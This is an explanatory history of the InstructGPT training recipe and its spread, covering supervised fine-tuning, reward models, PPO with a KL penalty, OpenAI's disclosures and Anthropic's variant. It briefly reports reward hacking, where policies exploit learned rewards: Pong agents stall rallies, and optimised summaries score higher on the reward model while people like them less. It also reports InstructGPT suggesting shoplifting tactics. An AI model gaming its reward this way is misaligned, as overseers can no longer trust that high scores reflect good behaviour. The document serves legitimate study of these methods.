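# How the InstructGPT training recipe spread to rival AI developers, 2022 to 2023

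## The three training stages and their shared origins before 2022

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI described in March 2022. Its developers started from GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives, and trained it in three stages to carry out written instructions. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that people had written. Then a second model learned to score answers, using comparisons that people had made between them. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model until its answers scored well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in full.

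By the end of 2023, Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI staff), Google's DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies had trained assistants using some or all parts of the InstructGPT recipe. Most of those parts were older than InstructGPT, and DeepMind had helped develop the earliest.

### From base model to imitation

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token in a text. If asked a question, it continues the text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen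 Institute for AI trained from a Llama 3.1 model, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

Both models produced the right name, so the base model had the fact. It rambled because it was trained to predict web text, and a web page containing those words might well continue in any of these ways. Ouyang and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between the objective of predicting the next token of a web page and that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the model bigger does not by itself remove this mismatch.

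*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the first stage, needs demonstrations: prompts paired with answers that people have written or chosen as good. The training rule stays the same as before. The model still predicts the next token, but now the next token of a demonstrated answer, and training drives down the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives that token after everything before it. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss; one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. Lambert puts the early recipes at roughly ten thousand examples, enough for a model to respond to a prompt as a question or task and to pick up some basic skills.

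*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) described weaknesses of imitation two years before InstructGPT. The loss does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless synonym. It also raises the probability of every demonstration, including the poor ones. In use, the model has to continue from its own text, which can drift away from anything in the demonstrations.

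### The reward model

The second stage replaces "write a good answer" with an easier request: say which of these answers is better. Its data are comparisons. A *reward model* usually begins as a copy of the SFT model in which developers swap the final layer, the one that picks the next token, for a layer that outputs a single number $r$. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

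The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the answer the person chose and 0.5 to the other. The gap is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the person had chosen the answer that scored 0.5, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. The correction made in training is also larger in the second case, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the person rejected (0.73, compared with 0.27 in the first case).

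Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took this rule from the Bradley-Terry statistical model of 1952. They likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning. They asked people for comparisons because people found these much easier to give consistently than scores.

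The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 would work exactly as well as 1.5 and 0.5. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. This stage leaves the assistant unchanged and produces a second model, which stands in for human judges in the third stage.

### Reinforcement learning, with two restraints

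The third stage requires prompts but no human-written answers. The SFT model, now called the *policy*, generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), although the human feedback reaches the policy only through the reward model. Lambert notes that this is an unusual form of reinforcement learning, because each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and a single score covers all the tokens in the answer.

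The score is only an estimate of what people would prefer, and a policy that chases it far enough will find answers on which the estimate is wrong. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

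If an answer scores 1.5, the penalty weight is 0.02 and the log-ratio is 20, the penalty is 0.4 and the final reward is 1.1. A hundred-token answer reaches a log-ratio of 20 if the policy makes each token about 22% more probable than the starting model did. An answer with a lower score of 1.2 but a log-ratio of only 2 would earn a higher reward, 1.16. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its output close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on.

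Developers choose separately how to use rewards to update a model's weights. OpenAI used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO uses an *advantage* $A_t$, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. For a language model, the action is a token, and the expectation comes from a *value model*, which predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more probable, and those with a negative advantage less probable.

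The danger is overshooting. A batch of answers is good evidence about the policy that wrote them and much poorer evidence about a policy that has since moved a long way off. PPO handles this by maximising

$$L_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(q_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(q_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

where $q_t$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Say the old policy gave a token probability 0.10 and the token had a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective. Going beyond 0.12 earns nothing more, so the incentive disappears until the next batch. The minimum in the formula makes this protection one-sided: if a token with a *negative* advantage has somehow become more probable, the clip does not apply and the correction goes through in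 full.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2. Without any clip or penalty it was −0.39, worse than random, though the average was negative only because of a very low score on one task, a running "half cheetah". The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the results illustrate why limiting policy updates can matter but don't measure how much it matters in a language model.

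The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but the clip only limits how much it can change in a single update. Many small updates could still move the policy any distance from its starting point, so the KL penalty grows with that total distance.

All this makes the third stage demanding to run. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a study from Fudan University and the Chinese company ByteDance, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) count four models that PPO has to coordinate. Training updates the policy, which generates the answers, and the value model, which predicts their reward. The reward model, which scores the answers, and the reference model, which supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, stay fixed. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy, value and reward models were all the same size. Zheng and colleagues found PPO unstable and sensitive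 to its settings, and wrote that the cost of failed runs made researchers reluctant to attempt the stage.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

By March 2022, any competitor could have read the earlier papers behind this method. Ouyang and colleagues state that their method follows two OpenAI papers, from 2019 and 2020, which both build on a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind.

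The idea of learning a reward from people goes back further still. Lambert begins his history with TAMER, a system in which people repeatedly scored an agent's actions and the agent learned from a model of those scores. But there was not yet evidence that the idea could work for large neural networks without an impossible amount of human labour. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical.

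Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy was still training. On eight simulated robot tasks, with about 700 comparisons per task, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the task's true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the policies improved substantially on most games, but the Qbert policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning because people gave credit for progress towards overtaking a car before the score increased.

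In the most striking result, the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour. A reward for backflips is hard to write by hand, and there was no true reward to compare the result against.

Two features of this work matter for what rivals did later. The policies started from scratch, with no demonstration stage. Christiano and colleagues also used reinforcement learning algorithms other than PPO: advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler method, for the Atari games and trust region policy optimisation for the robots. They wrote that any algorithm suited to the task would do.

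"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also showed a weakness of learned rewards. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the policy developed behaviour the reward model had never seen. On Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless identical rallies. The paper concluded that people need to keep supplying comparisons as the policy changes.

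### From text style to summaries

In his retrospective, Christiano describes an attempt to move to language models as early as mid-2017, with a prototype that did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who later went to DeepMind, then built a larger team at OpenAI, which published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The paper added PPO and the KL penalty to the method, borrowing the penalty from work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue.

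Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In two of the tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, in a cheerful style for one and a vividly descriptive style for the other. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and 5,000 such choices were enough for judges to prefer the trained model's text to the untuned model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Judges also preferred the cheerful version 77% of the time to text from a model trained on an automatic sentiment classifier, so the human judgments added something the classifier did not.

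The method worked less well for summarisation. After 60,000 labels, judges preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, but these figures overstate the policy's quality. The researchers called it a "smart copier" because 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, and 98% of those in its news summaries, were copied whole from the source. Copying the first three sentences of the text beat the policy on both datasets. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. On the Reddit posts, they agreed with the researchers' own choices 46% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The policy was therefore optimised for judgements that did not quite match what the researchers wanted.

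The imitation stage was optional in these experiments too. Ziegler and colleagues trained the copying policy by applying reinforcement learning directly to GPT-2. They also tried fine-tuning on human summaries first. That version copied far less, but it made more false statements and the labellers liked it less.

Stiennon and colleagues established the order of training stages that InstructGPT would use. They began with supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, then trained a reward model on comparisons, and finally ran PPO with the KL penalty. They worked with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Having seen the harm careless labels could do, they trained their labellers closely, answered questions in a shared chat room and collected data in large batches that they could check. Labellers now chose between two summaries, and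 they agreed with researchers 77% of the time.

Judges preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for those of a supervised model ten times as large. The policies wrote longer summaries, which at 6.7 billion parameters accounts for about a third of the gap between human feedback and supervised training. The comparison labels took thousands of hours of work, and the researchers did not have the resources to put the same effort into extra demonstrations as a control. The experiment therefore shows that adding comparisons and reinforcement learning helped a lot, but not that the effort was better spent there than on more examples to imitate. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the work outside OpenAI, on the openly available Pythia models.

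The same paper contains the clearest early evidence for the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies under penalties of different strengths and had people judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while people's actual preference fell.

Böhm and colleagues, working outside OpenAI at the same time as Ziegler and colleagues, also learned a reward from human ratings of summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning. By the end of 2020, all three stages had been published in their familiar order for one narrow task. Ouyang and colleagues extended them to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's service.

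### Helpful, honest and harmless

It is fairly clear what a labeller should prefer in a summary, but less so in a general assistant's responses. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) proposed the best-known standard, that an assistant should be *helpful, honest and harmless* (HHH).

A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, answers concisely and asks for any missing details. An honest assistant is accurate and calibrated, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. It must also be honest about its own abilities, which takes more than imitating the tone of a modest expert. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory output and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless"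 partly because they are easy to remember, and admitted that they are subjective and conflict with each other. Helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness when a user asks for help with something harmful, and the definitions do not specify exactly when the assistant should refuse.

Their paper also offers evidence on whether the second stage is useful. They compared training on preferences with plain imitation, using models of up to 52 billion parameters, and measured how well models trained each way could tell better answers from worse. Preference training did much better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization, but there was little difference on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests. They cite Christiano and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues as forerunners. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is an author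 of all three papers.

OpenAI also borrowed from Anthropic. Three months later, Ouyang and colleagues used Anthropic's words "helpful, honest, and harmless" to define what they wanted from InstructGPT. Amanda Askell is also a co-author of that paper, for work done before the move from OpenAI to Anthropic.

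## OpenAI: what the InstructGPT paper disclosed

The appendices to the InstructGPT paper contain much of what a competitor would have wanted. In them, Ouyang and colleagues report how many prompts went into each stage, how they chose their contractors, what instructions they gave them, and the training settings they used, down to the batch sizes. They did not release the data or the code. A company that already had a good base model could follow the procedure, but it had to pay people to produce the examples.

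### People and prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies, but they made the final choice subjectively. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

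OpenAI wanted to train on instructions from real customers, but customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. So the contractors wrote the first prompts, basing some on uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models. OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations alone and put it on the API in early 2021. It then collected what people typed into the Playground, a web page for trying the models, where it notified them that it might train on their prompts.

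| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The demonstrations were less varied than the first row suggests, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI turned each instruction into several training items. In the comparison set, about 46% of customers' prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and only 8% were chat. At least 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

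### Rankings and instructions

For each comparison prompt, a contractor rated between four and nine answers and then ranked them. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36, so the 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before OpenAI dropped the ties. This generated a lot of data for little labeling work, but the pairs overlapped heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because the same answer could appear in as many as eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. It also saved computation, since the reward model could process each of nine answers once instead of processing 36 pairs separately.

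OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. Reward models of 175 billion parameters were less stable in training and needed much more computing power to use, and early experiments with 6-billion-parameter ones gave equally strong policies. A rival could therefore use a reward model about a thirtieth the size of the policy it scored. Disagreement among the contractors whose choices it learned from limited the reward model's accuracy. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, and in a separate test reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 70% of the time.

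The paper prints a long excerpt from the labelling instructions. Contractors were to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

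But these instructions were for the final evaluation. When contractors produced the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues state this, but a rival that gave the printed instructions unchanged to its own labellers would have trained a model on different priorities from OpenAI's.

### PPO-ptx and the alignment tax

The PPO stage ran for 256,000 answers, with a KL penalty weight of 0.02 and a clip ratio of 0.2. It improved the model's answers to customers' prompts but made it worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an *alignment tax*, and they worried that it would give developers a reason to skip training models to behave well.

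Their remedy, *PPO-ptx*, keeps some of GPT-3's original training going during reinforcement learning. It adds a second term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

The first term is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. In the second term, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the term rises as the policy gets better at predicting that passage. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight such passages for every answer, which doubled the training time. The models OpenAI calls InstructGPT are the PPO-ptx versions.

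These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt (higher is better):

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension, F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic, F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense, % correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

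PPO-ptx recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag and did little for DROP. Most of the DROP loss was already present in the imitation-only model, before any reinforcement learning, which may explain why PPO-ptx helped so little there. On translation, nearly all the loss came from PPO. The split between the two stages is approximate, since the imitation-only model had trained for longer than the one from which PPO started. Results were better when the prompt included worked examples, with PPO-ptx scoring 69.9 on SQuAD against GPT-3's 69.8.

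Ouyang and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty. On their smallest model, they raised its weight as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the lost scores did not fully recover. One likely reason the scores stayed low is that the penalty compares the model being trained with its starting version only on answers to customers' prompts, which include very little French translation.

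All this took far less computing than the original training. The PPO-ptx run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

### What the training achieved

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's answers 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a *few-shot* prompt, which begins with examples of instructions being followed well, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They also preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, over those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

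The contractors who graded InstructGPT may have favoured it because it was trained on their own preferences. OpenAI therefore also used a second group who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since people had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results. Both groups of contractors came from the same two suppliers, so their agreement is limited evidence of what a wider public would prefer.

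InstructGPT also invented content less often. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are less consistent. Ouyang and colleagues report in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, they call the improvement in human ratings "small but significant", and in their acknowledgements they thank two colleagues for noticing that the automatic scores had exaggerated it.

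InstructGPT reduced toxic output by about 25% compared with GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive text, the largest InstructGPT scored 0.40 on an automatic toxicity measure, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including this one. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, and with the respectful prompt it did worse.

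Two other comparisons would have helped a rival decide where to spend its money. InstructGPT's answers beat the imitation-only model's 73% of the time, so the second and third stages added a good deal to the first. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks written as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the public collections' emphasis on tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

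### What a rival could not copy

The customers' prompts were the hardest part of the recipe for rivals to replace. OpenAI published statistics about them and some invented examples in the same style, but not the prompts themselves. It also withheld the demonstrations, rankings, training code and model weights. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had released their comparisons of summaries two years earlier.

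The paper describes how OpenAI had contractors write prompts, trained a first model on demonstrations, let people use it, and collected what they typed. A newcomer could still do the same, but it would need users, and its data would reflect its own users' requests and its own labellers' preferences rather than OpenAI's.

### Which OpenAI models used PPO

InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022, a few weeks before the paper came out. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the three stages. According to a footnote, the deployed models used the same human feedback and a "similar but slightly different" training method, which OpenAI promised to explain in a later publication.

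Few people noticed the footnote. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author apologised for blaming RLHF for odd behaviour in the API model text-davinci-002, which was not trained with RLHF. The author had discussed this with dozens of people over several months, and none had pointed out the mistake.

OpenAI then published an index of its models for researchers, which settled the question:

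| API model | Training method |
|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO against a reward model trained on human comparisons |

OpenAI called the method in the middle row FeedME, for "feedback made easy". Labellers score answers, and the model is trained to imitate the best ones, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. However, according to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned to reproduce their behaviour.

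Text-davinci-003 appeared on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, described it as "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model", in contrast to its predecessor. So for most of 2022, the year the InstructGPT paper appeared, OpenAI's main instruction-following model on the API did not use the paper's third stage, reinforcement learning.

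Customers may not have missed much. OpenAI's documentation from June 2023, which a blog reproduced as *OpenAI models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), describes text-davinci-002 as having "similar capabilities to text-davinci-003". Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, called the difference real but modest in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Replying to a commenter who credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, he said he thought the conversational format and easy access mattered much more, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

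Neither of them offered measurements. Comparing the two API models isn't a clean test of PPO, because OpenAI warned that models in its index might also differ in their training data. The 73% preference for InstructGPT over plain imitation doesn't settle the question either, because that imitation model had learned only from demonstrations, without the selected answers used in FeedME.

### ChatGPT and the end of detailed disclosure

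OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT on 30 November and described its training in two paragraphs. OpenAI started with a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series and used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in how it collected the data. Contractors, now called AI trainers, wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form. For the comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

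A rival could learn from the announcement that conversations needed their own demonstrations and rankings. But it gives no dataset sizes, labelling instructions, reward model size, training settings or test results, so readers had to go back to the InstructGPT paper for those.

OpenAI disclosed still less about GPT-4 in March 2023. The scope section of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* has one sentence on assistant training, which names RLHF. The report gives no further details of the model's size, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety.

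OpenAI's staff told a journalist a little more. The *Fortune* article *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that OpenAI spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 for safety and ease of use. Ryan Lowe, one of the InstructGPT paper's lead authors, told Kahn that some of the feedback came from ChatGPT's users and that GPT-4 itself had generated simulated conversations for its training. Rivals without a popular chatbot had no equivalent source of user feedback.

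Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that competition was the main reason for the secrecy and that safety would become a stronger reason as models grew more capable. He also told The Verge, in an interview that Silicon Republic quoted, that the company had been "wrong" to share its research publicly. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published in December 2025, found that OpenAI still did not state clearly how it acquired the training data for its newer models.

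The March 2022 paper therefore remained the fullest public description of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, although it describes an older model that mostly handled single requests. It is least informative about refusals. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a model that could "reject inappropriate requests", whereas Ouyang and colleagues had trained InstructGPT to prioritize helpfulness and left refusals for later work. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, their largest model suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

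## Anthropic: preference training without a demonstration stage

About five weeks after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published a method for training an assistant that would also refuse harmful requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They credit their reinforcement learning procedure to Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. They left out the InstructGPT stage in which a model imitates answers written by contractors.

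Their paper includes a short comparison with InstructGPT. OpenAI used a supervised stage, did not train for harmlessness, limited its reward models (which Anthropic calls preference models) to 6 billion parameters, and mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to keep test scores from falling. Anthropic did the opposite on all four points. Bai and colleagues thought the only essential steps were collecting human feedback, training a reward model on it and running reinforcement learning.

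Anthropic's own method had two further steps. Both come from Askell and colleagues' December 2021 paper, so Anthropic had them before OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper.

### A prompt in place of demonstrations

A base model will respond like an assistant if its prompt begins with examples of an assistant's conversations. Askell and colleagues used a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote them without much planning. None of the conversations contains a refusal, yet models given this prompt often avoided harmful behaviour.

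Such a long prompt uses up part of the text a model can read at once and requires extra computing on every request. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would avoid both problems, but it teaches the model something different. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt will predict 64 next, while fine-tuning on the list gives a model no particular tendency to predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it will pick up the counting pattern if someone begins a sequence.

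*Context distillation* trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is some other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the one in training. The loss is zero when the new model, without the prompt, gives every token the probability that the original gives it with the prompt.

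For the April 2022 models, half of the text $X$ came from pretraining data. The other half was questions and top-rated answers, formatted as conversations, from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. At each position, Bai and colleagues recorded the prompted 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most probable next tokens, then trained models of every size to match those probabilities. They used 350 million tokens.

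Anthropic's method still used some human examples, since people wrote the 14 conversations. But InstructGPT's supervised stage had used thousands of demonstrations, and Bai and colleagues considered their own step "much more like simple prompting" than like supervised training.

### Learning from votes on public websites

The other extra step, which Askell and colleagues called *preference model pretraining*, prepared the reward model. Paid comparisons are expensive, but Stack Exchange and Reddit users vote on one another's posts for free, and Wikipedia editors revert vandalism. Askell and colleagues turned these judgements into millions of pairs and trained reward models on them before using any paid comparisons. When only 500 pairs were available for the final task, this pretraining made reward models above about a billion parameters noticeably more accurate but did not seem to help smaller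 ones.

The researchers taught the model that the label "good" suits post A better than "bad" does, and that "bad" suits post B better than "good" does. This was more accurate than teaching it that A beats B, by an average of 5 percentage points with 500 pairs from the final task and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suggest that a model which has learned to rank posts by popularity must partly unlearn that ranking when a new task uses a different standard.

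Other developers made little use of the idea for years. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, describes Askell and colleagues' work as one of the few earlier attempts to use forum votes at scale. The Qwen and Fudan researchers trained reward models on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. Adding the resulting model to Qwen's training improved results on the Qwen team's internal tests by 4% to 8%. With more data, the reward models got better at spotting errors but no better at predicting subjective preferences.

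### Separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic collected its comparisons through a chat window. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation, making about four choices per conversation. About 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. Bai and colleagues selected them for the quality and variety of their writing and did not filter them by how well they judged answers. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in Stiennon and colleagues' work.

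Anthropic also gave the crowdworkers much less instruction than OpenAI gave its contractors. It let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work.

For the helpfulness data, the crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the better reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, a practice called *red-teaming*, and chose the *worse* one. The researchers later reversed those choices for training.

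Three kinds of model supplied the replies. The second used *rejection sampling*, in which it generated several answers, usually 16, and showed the one the reward model scored highest.

| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

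### PPO and weekly retraining

For reinforcement learning, Anthropic used PPO with the same clip ratio as OpenAI, 0.2, but gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unnecessary. They took 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and had a language model write another 369,000 in the same style.

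The weekly updates gave the reward model better answers to learn from. Most of its training examples were mediocre, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers that score higher than almost anything in the data. Christiano and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they trained an agent to play Pong. Anthropic had crowdworkers compare answers from its best policies, added these comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. It repeated this about once a week for five weeks. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied, so the researchers deployed several versions at once.

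Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two policies with identical settings, one on 44,000 comparisons from the first row of the table and the other on the same number drawn equally from all three rows. Crowdworkers preferred the second. This shows that comparisons between better answers are more useful for training, though it does not separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of rejection sampling.

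### Reward and distance from the starting model

During training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times the divergence.

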